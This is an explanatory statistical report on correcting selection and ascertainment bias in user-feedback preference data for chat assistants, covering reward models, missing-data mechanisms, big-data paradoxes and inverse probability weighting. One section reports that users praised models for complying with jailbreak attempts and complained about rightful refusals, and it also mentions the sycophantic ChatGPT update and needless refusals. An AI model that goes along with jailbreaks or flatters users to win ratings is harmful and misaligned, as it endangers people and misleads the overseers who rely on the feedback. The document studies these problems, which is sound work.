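# Correcting selection and ascertainment bias in preference data from deployed AI models

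## What feedback do deployed models yield, and how can it be biased?

Preference data record which of a language model's answers people liked. Companies that run chat assistants collect some of these data from paid raters and some from the public, who press a thumbs-up button, pick one of two answers, or complain in their next message. The companies use the data to train the next version of the assistant. Public feedback costs little and comes from people with real problems to solve, but it is unrepresentative. Most users never give feedback, those who do differ from those who don't, and users cannot report mistakes they do not notice. Users also judge only the answers that the deployed model happened to write. Epidemiologists and survey statisticians have long worked on similar problems, such as surveys that most people ignore and medical records that contain only what a doctor looked for.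 Whether their corrections work for chat assistants depends on how the feedback arises.

### How feedback enters training

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the steps. Engineers first train the model on example answers written by humans or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

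People cannot grade every answer in that loop. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and let it do the grading. The usual raw material is a choice between two answers to the same prompt, and the usual link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If x is the prompt, a and a′ are the two answers, and r is the score, then

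P(a beats a′ | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all recorded pairs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that choices identify only the gap between two scores, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine the gap but not the absolute scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt, for example, changes no predicted choice. Where users rate single answers instead, the reward model is an ordinary classifier that predicts the chance of approval.

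Developers then train the assistant to write answers with a high average score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training therefore pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model systematically overrates. But user feedback is rarely the only influence. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Meta assistant against three reward models at once, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0.1 or 0.3 for the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart.

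### What users leave behind

In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the common ways to ask people directly for feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives one bit of feedback on one answer. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, and the public comparison site Chatbot Arena does the same but allows a tie. Lambert notes that even allowing ties changes the data. Most developers train on the paired choices and keep ratings of single answers as secondary data, but they sometimes train on those ratings too. For example, the update that OpenAI withdrew used thumbs from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal.

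Emoji reactions are an even lighter form of feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do so on roughly one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were common enough, clear in meaning, and correlated with users returning. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%, and a similar rise in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds.

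Other signals come from people who are not trying to give feedback. They copy an answer into a document, share it with a friend, or react to it in their next message. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) sorts such messages into praise, criticism and requests to redo the answer. Interpreting these reactions takes judgement. The scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) treat silence, sarcasm, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort rather than the result as no clear verdict. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained on what users wrote in their follow-ups, in addition to whether the reaction was good or bad. This helped on short test questions but not on longer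 and more complex ones.

Whether a signal records disapproval as well as approval matters a great deal for correcting the data. Thumbs record both, so silence only means that the opinion is missing. Hearts, copies and shares record only approval, so silence can come from users who disliked the answer or from users who liked it but did not act. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits users into four groups by whether they liked the answer and whether they were disposed to act on their opinion. Only users who liked the answer and were disposed to act leave a trace. That disposition also varies with the task. People copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they enjoyed it. Meta nevertheless trained its reward model on labels of 1 for a heart and 0 for everything else, so a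 contented user who gave no heart counted the same as an annoyed one.

### Why the average rating is not the satisfaction rate

Each conversation has a prompt x and an answer a. Y is 1 if the user is satisfied with the answer and 0 if not, whether or not the user says so. R is 1 if the user gives feedback and 0 if not. With two-sided feedback, the company knows x, a and R for every conversation in its logs, but knows Y only where R = 1. A conversation's response probability, or propensity, is the chance that it receives feedback.

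An average over the ratings is an average over conversations with R = 1. It therefore estimates P(Y=1 | R=1), the share of satisfied users among those who responded, while the company wants P(Y=1), as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, stress in their work on the problem at Cisco. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Y=1 | R=1) = P(Y=1) × P(R=1 | Y=1) / P(R=1).

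The share of approving ratings matches the share of satisfied users only if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate. Let κ, the response ratio, be the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. The odds of approval among the ratings are then the true odds divided by κ, regardless of how many ratings are collected. For example, if 75% of users are satisfied, the true odds are 3 to 1, and with κ = 3 only 50% of the ratings are approving.

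Suppose an assistant holds 10,000 conversations, 6,000 about coding and 4,000 asking for personal advice. (The mix is invented. Computer programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.) If 80% of the coding users and 50% of the advice users are satisfied, that makes 4,800 plus 2,000 satisfied users, so true satisfaction is 68%. The following two cases show how these users might respond.

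| Group | Conversations | Response rate, pattern 1 | Ratings, pattern 1 | Response rate, pattern 2 | Ratings, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, satisfied | 4,800 | 1% | 48 | 1% | 48 |
| Coding, dissatisfied | 1,200 | 1% | 12 | 3% | 36 |
| Advice, satisfied | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 2% | 40 |
| Advice, dissatisfied | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 6% | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.6% | 260 | 2.4% | 244 |
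| Share satisfied | 68% | | 57% | | 36% |

In pattern 1, the response rate depends only on the topic. Advice accounts for 40% of the conversations but 77% of the ratings, so its lower approval rate has too much weight in the overall average, which is 57% (148 approvals among 260 ratings). Within each topic the ratings are accurate, at 50% for advice and 80% for the other topic.

In pattern 2, dissatisfied users respond three times as often as satisfied ones within each topic. The company gets 88 approvals among 244 ratings, or 36%, and would think that most users were dissatisfied when two thirds were satisfied. Splitting the ratings by topic no longer gives the right answers, because it puts approval at 57% for coding and 25% for advice.

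If users had a heart button instead of thumbs, pattern 1 would produce 148 hearts and 9,852 conversations without feedback, including 6,652 in which the user was satisfied. Users would heart 0.8% of coding answers and 2.5% of advice answers. Ranking quality by hearts per answer would therefore put advice well above coding, when the true order is the reverse.

### Names for what goes wrong

Both patterns produce selection bias, which is error that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about. The standard medical example is UK Biobank, a health database that invited 9.2 million people, of whom 5.5% took part. Volunteers for a health study tend to be healthy. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.4% of participants reported poor health, against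 9.3% of the comparable population in the census. *Collider scope* reports that 11% of participants smoked, against 19% of the general population. Medical records can instead overrepresent sick people. *Mapping Preeclampsia Risk Thresholds to Screen-Positive Rates in Routine First-Trimester Screening* audited hospital data on pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It found the condition four to six times as common among pregnancies with a documented outcome as outside benchmarks would suggest, because the women who came back into the database were disproportionately those with complications. Chat feedback can also be biased in either direction, depending on whether it comes from a heart button, which attracts delighted users, or a complaint box, which attracts annoyed ones.

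The reason feedback is missing determines what an analyst can do about it. If a server fault deletes one rating in twenty regardless of content, the ratings are missing completely at random, and the only harm is a smaller sample. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the clinical example of a dropped test tube.

Feedback is missing at random when whether a user gives it depends only on things the company records for every conversation. Despite the name, the recorded and missing feedback can differ greatly. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses the example of blood pressure. Doctors measure it more often in old people and people with heart disease, who tend to have higher values, so the recorded average is too high. But among patients of the same age and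 heart health, those with and without a measurement may well have the same average blood pressure. Pattern 1 has this structure. Across all 10,000 conversations, dissatisfied users are 1.6 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, but only because more of them came for advice, and the company knows the topic of every conversation.

When whether users give feedback depends on their opinion, even among conversations that look alike in the records, the opinions are missing not at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth use the example of body mass index. A doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh the patient and record the result, so records lean towards high values even among patients who match on everything else. Pattern 2 shows the same kind of bias in chatbot feedback. An analyst cannot tell from the ratings alone whether responding depends on opinion. The coding ratings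 in pattern 2, 48 approvals and 36 disapprovals, would look the same if only 57% of coding users were satisfied and everyone responded at a rate of 1.4%. Some methods assume that, within a topic, responding is unrelated to satisfaction. Morandi and Viswanathan call this a strong assumption, and their preferred model relaxes it.

Ascertainment bias, in its narrower sense, is error that arises because some outcomes are less likely than others to be noticed. This is a separate problem from selection bias, although the broader definition in *Ascertainment bias*, an entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference on research errors, overlaps with it. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) discusses a study in which people who started taking statins had more diabetes. Part of the explanation may be that these patients saw doctors more often, and doctors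 who test more find more early diabetes, which often has no symptoms. Death, by contrast, is hard to overlook. Software faults also vary in how easy they are to notice. Users can tell when code doesn't run, but they may sincerely give a thumbs-up to code with a security hole. No opinion is missing in that case (Y = 1 and R = 1), so even a 100% response rate would not reveal the fault.

Positivity is the requirement that every kind of case one wants to learn about has some chance of being in the data. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, give the example of a drug that doctors never prescribe to patients with a certain condition. Prescription records cannot show how those patients would respond to it, however many records there are. Clinical trials have the same problem when their entry rules exclude some patients, and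 *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* recommends drawing conclusions about a narrower population. With a chatbot, the excluded cases include kinds of answers that the earlier model never writes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that no dataset could contain every possible text, so in practice one can only hope that it contains every combination of relevant features, such as formal and informal answers to both professional and private questions. If the earlier model always answers professional questions formally, researchers cannot use its users' ratings to separate the effect of tone from that of topic.

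These biases differ from noise, which arises when people hit the wrong button or disagree about the same answer. Suppose that all 10,000 users responded and that 5% of them, at random, pressed the opposite of what they meant. The measured satisfaction would be 66.2% instead of 68%, but a better-liked answer would still score higher than a less-liked one if slips were equally common for both. Collecting more ratings reduces chance variation but not bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated judges that favour long answers, where more judged examples only make the biased estimate more precise. Users' failure to notice faults also causes bias rather than noise, because nearly all the resulting rating errors are towards approval.

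### From the public to the training set

A judgement passes through several filters before it reaches a reward model, and R describes only the last. Weighting ratings by the response probability, the standard correction for users who give no rating, therefore does not account for the earlier filters.

The first filter on feedback is who uses the assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, 2025) estimates that ChatGPT reached around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025. Early adopters were disproportionately male, but that gap has since narrowed dramatically, so older feedback came from a different population than the product's current users. The second filter is whose conversations the company may train on. Providers commonly exclude business customers by default and let individuals opt out, so a company could have plenty of ratings on homework help and almost none on contract review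 at law firms.

Users also write the prompts whose answers they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and receive answers full of jargon, which they like. A reward model trained on those ratings without information about who gave them may score jargon highly for patients too. The model deployed at the time determines which answer each prompt receives. Frauen and colleagues call such logged data policy-induced, meaning that the system's past behaviour, rather than a random draw, determined which answers users could judge. Users then have to notice what is good or bad about an answer, which is easy when a program crashes but hard when the answer contains an invented legal deadline.

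Finally, the user has to respond, and the product's design influences that response. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback, argues that the available buttons and forms amplify some perspectives and marginalise others. Meta's users gave hearts mostly in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and Han and colleagues noticed that people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

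## Who gives feedback, and does a large volume make up for those who do not?

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely see who pressed a feedback button and who did not. Liu and colleagues note that few conversation logs are available for newer models. Outside researchers mostly use public collections of conversations and look for feedback in users' follow-up messages. A popular source is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT models and kept the conversations of people who agreed to publication.

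### What users write after an answer

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, drew 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, each consisting of a request, an answer and the user's next message. They had a language model sort the next messages by whether they expressed an opinion of the answer, and told it to count only strong and explicit evidence, such as "This is wrong" or "Perfect answer." About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read 200 of the messages and found the positive and negative labels mostly right. Of the neutral messages, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

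Complaints outnumbered praise by 17 to 1 in WildChat, but the ratio of failed to successful answers may have been lower, because users can get a better answer by complaining and gain nothing by giving praise. The response ratio κ implied by these counts depends on the share of users who were satisfied, which WildChat does not record. If 68% were satisfied, as in the running example, dissatisfied users were 36 times as likely as satisfied ones to give feedback. If 50% were, they were 17 times as likely. The two groups would have been equally likely to give feedback only if about 6% of users were satisfied.

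The sample includes only exchanges in which the user wrote again, so it misses people who got what they needed and left, as well as people who gave up. Peng and colleagues also removed conversations in languages other than English and Chinese, requests that needed images or web searches, and conversations of more than 20 turns.

Liu and colleagues found far more feedback in the same collection. They labelled 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request or a request for missing detail as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues' model classed anything ambiguous as neutral. A company that trains on follow-up messages can therefore find feedback in a fifth of them or in nearly all of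 them, depending on how it defines feedback.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues labelled 74 conversations from LMSYS, a collection from Chatbot Arena, where people come to test models rather than to get work done. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. One likely reason for the rise is that conversations go on longer when the first answer falls short. These figures are not rates for the whole collection, because the researchers reused conversations that an earlier team had picked for labelling feedback.

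Some dissatisfied users show no sign of it in their messages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect dissatisfaction from users' messages, using the users' own reports as labels. In English conversations, 17.8% of the labels reported dissatisfaction. (WildChat's similar figure of 17% counts complaints instead.) The models were scored on how well they found dissatisfied users without raising false alarms. Random guessing scores about 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%. The best model scored around 33%, about 15 points above random guessing. Users' wording therefore carries some information about silent dissatisfaction, but far too little to replace the missing opinions.

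### Praise for jailbreaks, complaints about refusals

Liu and colleagues also asked what kind of request draws praise. From each collection, they took 1,000 prompts whose answers users had praised, 1,000 whose answers users had complained about, and 1,000 at random, and scored them all with an automatic toxicity scorer. In both collections, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. In the examples they read, users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of the prompts that drew praise in LMSYS were attempts at jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules), and the users were praising the model to coax it further, so their praise is a poor guide to whether the answer was good.

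Praised prompts had the lowest average quality of the three groups in LMSYS but the highest in WildChat, perhaps because WildChat users were praising good answers to hard, specific questions. The labels behind these comparisons are also unreliable. Hand-labelling thousands of conversations was impractical, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini. On the fully hand-labelled conversations, it correctly judged whether a message contained feedback only 41.6% of the time and found 35.9% of the feedback. The 1,000 "praised" prompts are therefore those where the model detected praise, and small differences in toxicity could partly reflect which feedback it detects best.

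Complaints about refusals do more measurable damage. Peng and colleagues turned WildChat into a training set of about 186,000 answers, labeled from 1 (the user rejected the answer) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied). While checking the set, they noticed users complaining when the model had rightly declined a harmful request. They then had a language model check whether each negatively labeled answer was a refusal and whether the request was harmful, and corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the set, as a result.

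They then trained a reward model of four billion parameters with and without the corrections, and tested both versions on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. On harmful requests, where the better answer is a refusal, the version trained on uncorrected labels was right 28.5% of the time. This is worse than chance, so the model had learned to score the harmful answer higher. With the corrections, it was right 90.4% of the time. But on ordinary requests, where the better answer is the helpful one, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Scores for chat, mathematics and code changed by about a point or less.

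The correction made the reward model far better at recognising proper refusals and noticeably worse at recognising needless ones. The size of the gain also depended on another step, relabelling 12,310 neutral messages as positive because the same user had praised a similar exchange within two turns. Without that step, the 572 corrections still raised the refusal score from 39.7% to 68.3%. So few labels probably had such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of WildChat answers. If they were equally rare in Peng and colleagues' training set, it would contain fewer than 1,900 refusals, and about a third or more of them would have had wrong labels.

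When a model refuses a harmful request, only the person who made the request gets to rate the refusal, so the ratings leave out anyone the refusal might have protected. Standard methods for missing data would not have detected this problem, because the users did respond and their ratings reflected real dissatisfaction.

User feedback is still useful. Peng and colleagues' larger reward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, against 62.8% for the best of eight models trained mostly on paired comparisons, although it trailed most of them on an older test. Some of that advantage may come from the labelling model rather than the users, because its instructions for the full dataset let it judge the answer itself when a user's message was unclear. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) offers cleaner evidence by comparing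 revisions that a model wrote with and without seeing the user's feedback, including on synthetic cases with a known right answer. Revisions informed by feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. Automated judges frequently preferred the worse version, which may explain why studies that rely on such judges find feedback unhelpful. However, a complaint that is very informative about one answer may still come from an unusual user.

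### Whose conversations are in the data

WildChat's users are anonymous, so nobody knows how closely they resemble the public. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), they are probably more technically minded than average, since the chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. Heavy users also dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

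That concentration makes the feedback less useful for training. Peng and colleagues built pairs of equally large training sets, one with feedback from ten times as many people as the other. The reward models trained on feedback from more people consistently did better. Ten thousand ratings from a hundred enthusiasts are less useful than ten thousand from ten thousand people, even if the enthusiasts are typical users.

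ChatGPT has good data on use but much less on feedback. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations. According to Gizmodo, the study excluded minors, and users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. A passage quoted in National Review says that users rated answers higher when they had asked for information or advice than when they had asked for other things. An automatic satisfaction classifier showed the same difference, so it may be real, although people may simply complain less often about bad advice than about bad code.

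The ChatGPT study leaves out business customers, and WildChat leaves out anyone who declined to share their conversations. Researchers would therefore need the companies' own records to tell whether people who opt out are harder to please than others.

Suppose that the 10,000 conversations in the running example are only those that the company may train on, and that another 10,000 come from business customers and people who opted out. If half of these excluded users are satisfied, satisfaction across the whole product is 59%. A method that perfectly corrected for silence among the first 10,000 would estimate 68%, which is correct for those users but nine points too high for the whole product. If its contracts allow, the company could count the excluded conversations, but it could not learn from the ratings what those users thought.

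### Why more ratings do not help

Explicit feedback often comes from under a few percent of interactions, according to Morandi and Viswanathan, and Meta's heart reactions come from about 0.1% of messages. At these rates, a product with hundreds of millions of users still collects a vast number of ratings. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly when a large volume of data makes up for the missing responses.

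Let f be the response rate, meaning the share of all conversations that receive a rating. Let σ be the standard deviation of opinion across all conversations, whether rated or not, and let ρ be the correlation across those same conversations between giving feedback (R) and being satisfied (Y). Then

average rating − true average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

The formula follows from writing the average rating as the mean of R × Y divided by the mean of R. Subtracting the mean of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as R is √(f(1−f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term, √((1−f)/f). Because this is only algebra, it holds for any dataset, however it was collected, as long as people's recorded opinions are their true ones.

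Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is close to zero in a random sample, because who answers is left to chance, but it need not be when people choose whether to answer.

In pattern 2, where dissatisfied users respond three times as often as satisfied ones on the same topic, 244 of 10,000 users give a rating, so f is 0.0244 and the middle term is 6.32. With 68% of users satisfied, σ is √(0.68 × 0.32), or 0.466. Satisfaction among the raters is 36%, an error of −32 points, and solving for ρ gives −0.11. When so few people respond, the correlation cannot get far from zero, so a value that would look negligible in most fields can accompany a large error. If all 244 raters had been dissatisfied, the correlation would still have been only −0.23.

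Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people whose average opinion would typically be just as far off. For a large population it is very nearly

f / ((1−f) × ρ²).

For pattern 2 this comes to 0.0250 / 0.0117, or about 2, so the company would have done about as well by asking two users picked at random. The average of two random opinions is typically off by 33 points, and the estimate from the 244 ratings is off by 32.

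The population size does not appear in this formula, so having more users does not help if they behave the same way. The following table adds two variations on pattern 2. In one, every group of users responds three times as often. In the other, there are 10,000 times as many users, and their habits are unchanged. The margin of error is the 95% margin an analyst would calculate by treating the ratings as a random sample.

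| Case | Conversations | Ratings | Measured satisfaction (true: 68%) | Usual margin of error | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 10,000 | 260 | 57% | ±6 points | −0.04 | 18 |
| Pattern 2 | 10,000 | 244 | 36% | ±6 points | −0.11 | 2 |
| Pattern 2, response rates tripled | 10,000 | 732 | 36% | ±3.5 points | −0.19 | 2 |
| Pattern 2, 10,000 times the users | 100 million | 2.44 million | 36% | ±0.06 points | −0.11 | 2 |

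With 100 million conversations, the company would have 2.44 million ratings and would report that between 36.0% and 36.1% of users were satisfied. The estimate would be no closer to 68% than before, but it would look far more trustworthy. The error would grow from 11 to about 1,080 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. Meng sums this up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

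Tripling every group's response rate doesn't help either, because it leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged. A campaign to get more feedback improves the estimate only if it brings in proportionally more of the satisfied users who now stay silent. Reducing the correlation ρ does help, since halving it at a given response rate quadruples the effective sample size.

Correlations much smaller than the one in pattern 2 can still make a large sample much less accurate. Meng compared responses to a large survey about voting for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election with the actual result, and found a ρ of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

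Meng could calculate ρ because the election result provided the true value. A chat company can't calculate it from ratings alone, because ρ is a correlation with responding and the ratings contain no information about people who didn't respond. The "effective sample size" that survey firms usually report with weighted results doesn't solve this problem. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, this older measure accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not for selection bias that remains after weighting. A company could therefore get a large effective sample size by this measure even if its ratings were only as informative as two randomly sampled opinions.

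### A test on vaccination surveys

Covid vaccination gave researchers another rare chance to check large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of US adults with the government's count of first doses up to May 2021. The largest survey recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 per round, and an Axios-Ipsos poll about 1,000.

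By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, the Census Bureau's by 14, and the small poll by 4.2. The small poll's 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the official figure. In April, its 250,000 weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than 10 random responses would. But a small sample doesn't guarantee quality. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure.

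Studies from other countries found errors of similar size or larger. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey with a median of 25,000 responses to one with 2,700. The larger survey was off by 37 points on average and the smaller by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found errors ranging from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high in 34 German estimates for adults under 60. Seven of the eight early surveys gave underestimates, but most of the significant errors overall were overestimates. Even the direction of a bias can therefore change within a year, so a company that measured κ once could not safely keep using that value.

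Defenders of the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that its purpose was to detect trends and local differences, which small polls cannot do, and that for some such purposes its effective sample size was thousands of responses a week or more. The argument is sound if the bias stays constant, because a constant error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. But Bradley and colleagues found that the errors had grown from a few percentage points in January, so the two large surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. The surveys' rankings of states were poor in March and much better in May.

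AI companies could make the same defence, since they often care less about the overall satisfaction rate than about which of two versions is better. In pattern 2, the ratings correctly put coding above advice because κ is 3 for both. But a new version with a more apologetic tone might make dissatisfied users less inclined to complain. That would lower κ, and the new version would get better ratings without satisfying any more users.

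Better weighting could have fixed part of the vaccination error. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education. People with no college education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. But the Census Bureau's survey adjusted for education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the small poll using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The poll's overestimate grew by one point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points at the time. Most of the small poll's advantage came from how it recruited people, which included mailing invitations to a random sample of addresses and lending tablets to people without internet access.

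## How does inverse probability weighting correct for silent users?

The vaccination surveys adjusted their answers for who had responded, but the adjustment could only use the information available about everyone else. A chat company has an advantage over most pollsters because its logs cover unrated conversations as fully as rated ones. Inverse probability weighting uses this information to weight each rating by 1 divided by the chance that such a conversation is rated. If one in a hundred similar conversations is rated, each rating represents a hundred conversations.

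### The estimator

Let x now stand for everything the company records about a conversation whether or not the user rates it, including the prompt, the answer, the topic and the language. Let p(x) be the response probability and N the number of conversations. The estimated satisfaction rate is

(1/N) Σ R·Y / p(x).

The sum runs over all conversations, but silent users contribute zero because R = 0, so the company never needs an opinion it doesn't have. To see that the estimate is right on average, take conversations that share the same x:

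E[R·Y / p(x) | x] = E[R·Y | x] / p(x)

= E[R | x] × E[Y | x] / p(x)

= E[Y | x].

The first line divides by p(x), so p(x) must not be zero, a condition called positivity. The second line uses the assumption that feedback is missing at random, meaning that responding is unrelated to satisfaction among conversations with the same x. The expected value of the product is then the product of the expected values. The third line holds because E[R | x] is p(x) by definition. Averaging over all conversations then gives P(Y=1), the true satisfaction rate.

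In pattern 1 of the running example, 1% of coding users and 5% of advice users respond, whatever their opinion. The company receives 48 approvals for coding and 100 for advice. Dividing each count by its response rate gives 48/0.01 + 100/0.05 = 4,800 + 2,000 = 6,800 satisfied users out of 10,000. This is 68%, the true figure, whereas the raw ratings gave 57%.

The estimate can still be far off in any one month. If 55 satisfied coding users respond instead of 48, it rises by seven points. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) gives a formula for the variance that non-response adds. When the company has logged every conversation, this variance is the sum of Y² × (1 − p(x)) / p(x) over all conversations, divided by N². For pattern 1, the typical error is 7.2 points. Most of this error comes from chance variation in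 the number of people who respond, which the company can remove by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. The normalised version has a slight bias in small samples, but its typical error is about 3.5 points.

Uneven weights also make the ratings less informative. A common way to measure the loss is to divide the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here 60 coding ratings have a weight of 100 and 200 advice ratings have a weight of 20, which gives 10,000² / 680,000 = 147. The 260 weighted ratings are about as informative as 147 equally weighted ones, mainly because 60 of them represent 60% of the conversations.

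### Estimating who responds

Survey designers choose the chance that each person receives an invitation. Nobody chooses the chance that a chat user presses a button, so the company has to estimate it. With two topics it can simply count, since 60 ratings from 6,000 coding conversations make 1%. With many features, the usual method is logistic regression,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))),

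where the company chooses the coefficients b to predict as well as possible which conversations received a rating. Opinions play no part in this step. Silent users are as useful as the others for fitting the model, because the company knows that they did not respond.

This correction works only if the company has kept the unrated conversations. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) proposes a similar correction for consumer surveys, which requires a complete record of who received an invitation and who responded. Without that record, its procedure reports that no correction is available. A developer who downloads a collection of rated answers with no matching record of the unrated ones likewise can't make the correction.

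Earlier turns of a conversation may also affect whether the user responds. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) suggests converting the conversation so far into a fixed-length list of numbers and using it as a predictor.

Dagdoug and Haziza warn against including features that predict whether users respond but have nothing to do with their opinions. Suppose that a product gets 5,000 conversations on phones, where the rating button is hard to find and 1% of users respond, and 5,000 on computers, where 5% do. If both groups are equally satisfied, the plain average of the 300 ratings is already correct. Weighting by device leaves it correct on average but makes it about as precise as a plain average of 167 ratings. The model that best predicts responding may therefore produce worse weights than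 a less accurate one.

Flexible machine-learning models can find patterns that logistic regression misses, but their errors carry over directly into the weights. In simulations by Dagdoug and Haziza, the estimates ranged from nearly unbiased to substantially off, depending on the type of model and its settings. Statistical offices often use a simpler method, sorting people into groups with similar estimated response probabilities and then using each group's actual response rate.

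### Post-stratification

When x is only a group label, weighting gives the same result as an older method called post-stratification. The analyst averages the ratings within each group and weights each average by the group's share of all conversations. For pattern 1 this is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The methods agree because inverse probability weighting divides a group's approvals by its estimated response probability, which is its number of ratings divided by its number of conversations. The result equals the group's approval rate multiplied by its number of conversations.

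The correction assumes that, within each group, the people who responded are as satisfied as those who didn't. Narrower groups make this more plausible but leave fewer ratings in each, and a group with no ratings has no average. Morandi and Viswanathan form topic groups automatically from the text of the prompts and use a statistical model that pulls the estimates for groups with few ratings towards the overall average. In their test, they dropped 9,768 of 20,000 interactions because the grouping procedure could not place them in any topic. Their corrected figure therefore describes only the traffic that fits a recognisable topic, about half of the total. A company that did the same would learn little about its unusual requests.

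### Response probabilities near zero

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 conversations are about tax and that only one tax user in a thousand leaves a rating. Nine times out of ten, no tax rating arrives, and the estimate leaves those conversations out entirely. When one does arrive, it is weighted to count as 1,000 conversations, ten times the actual number. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but no single estimate is reliable.

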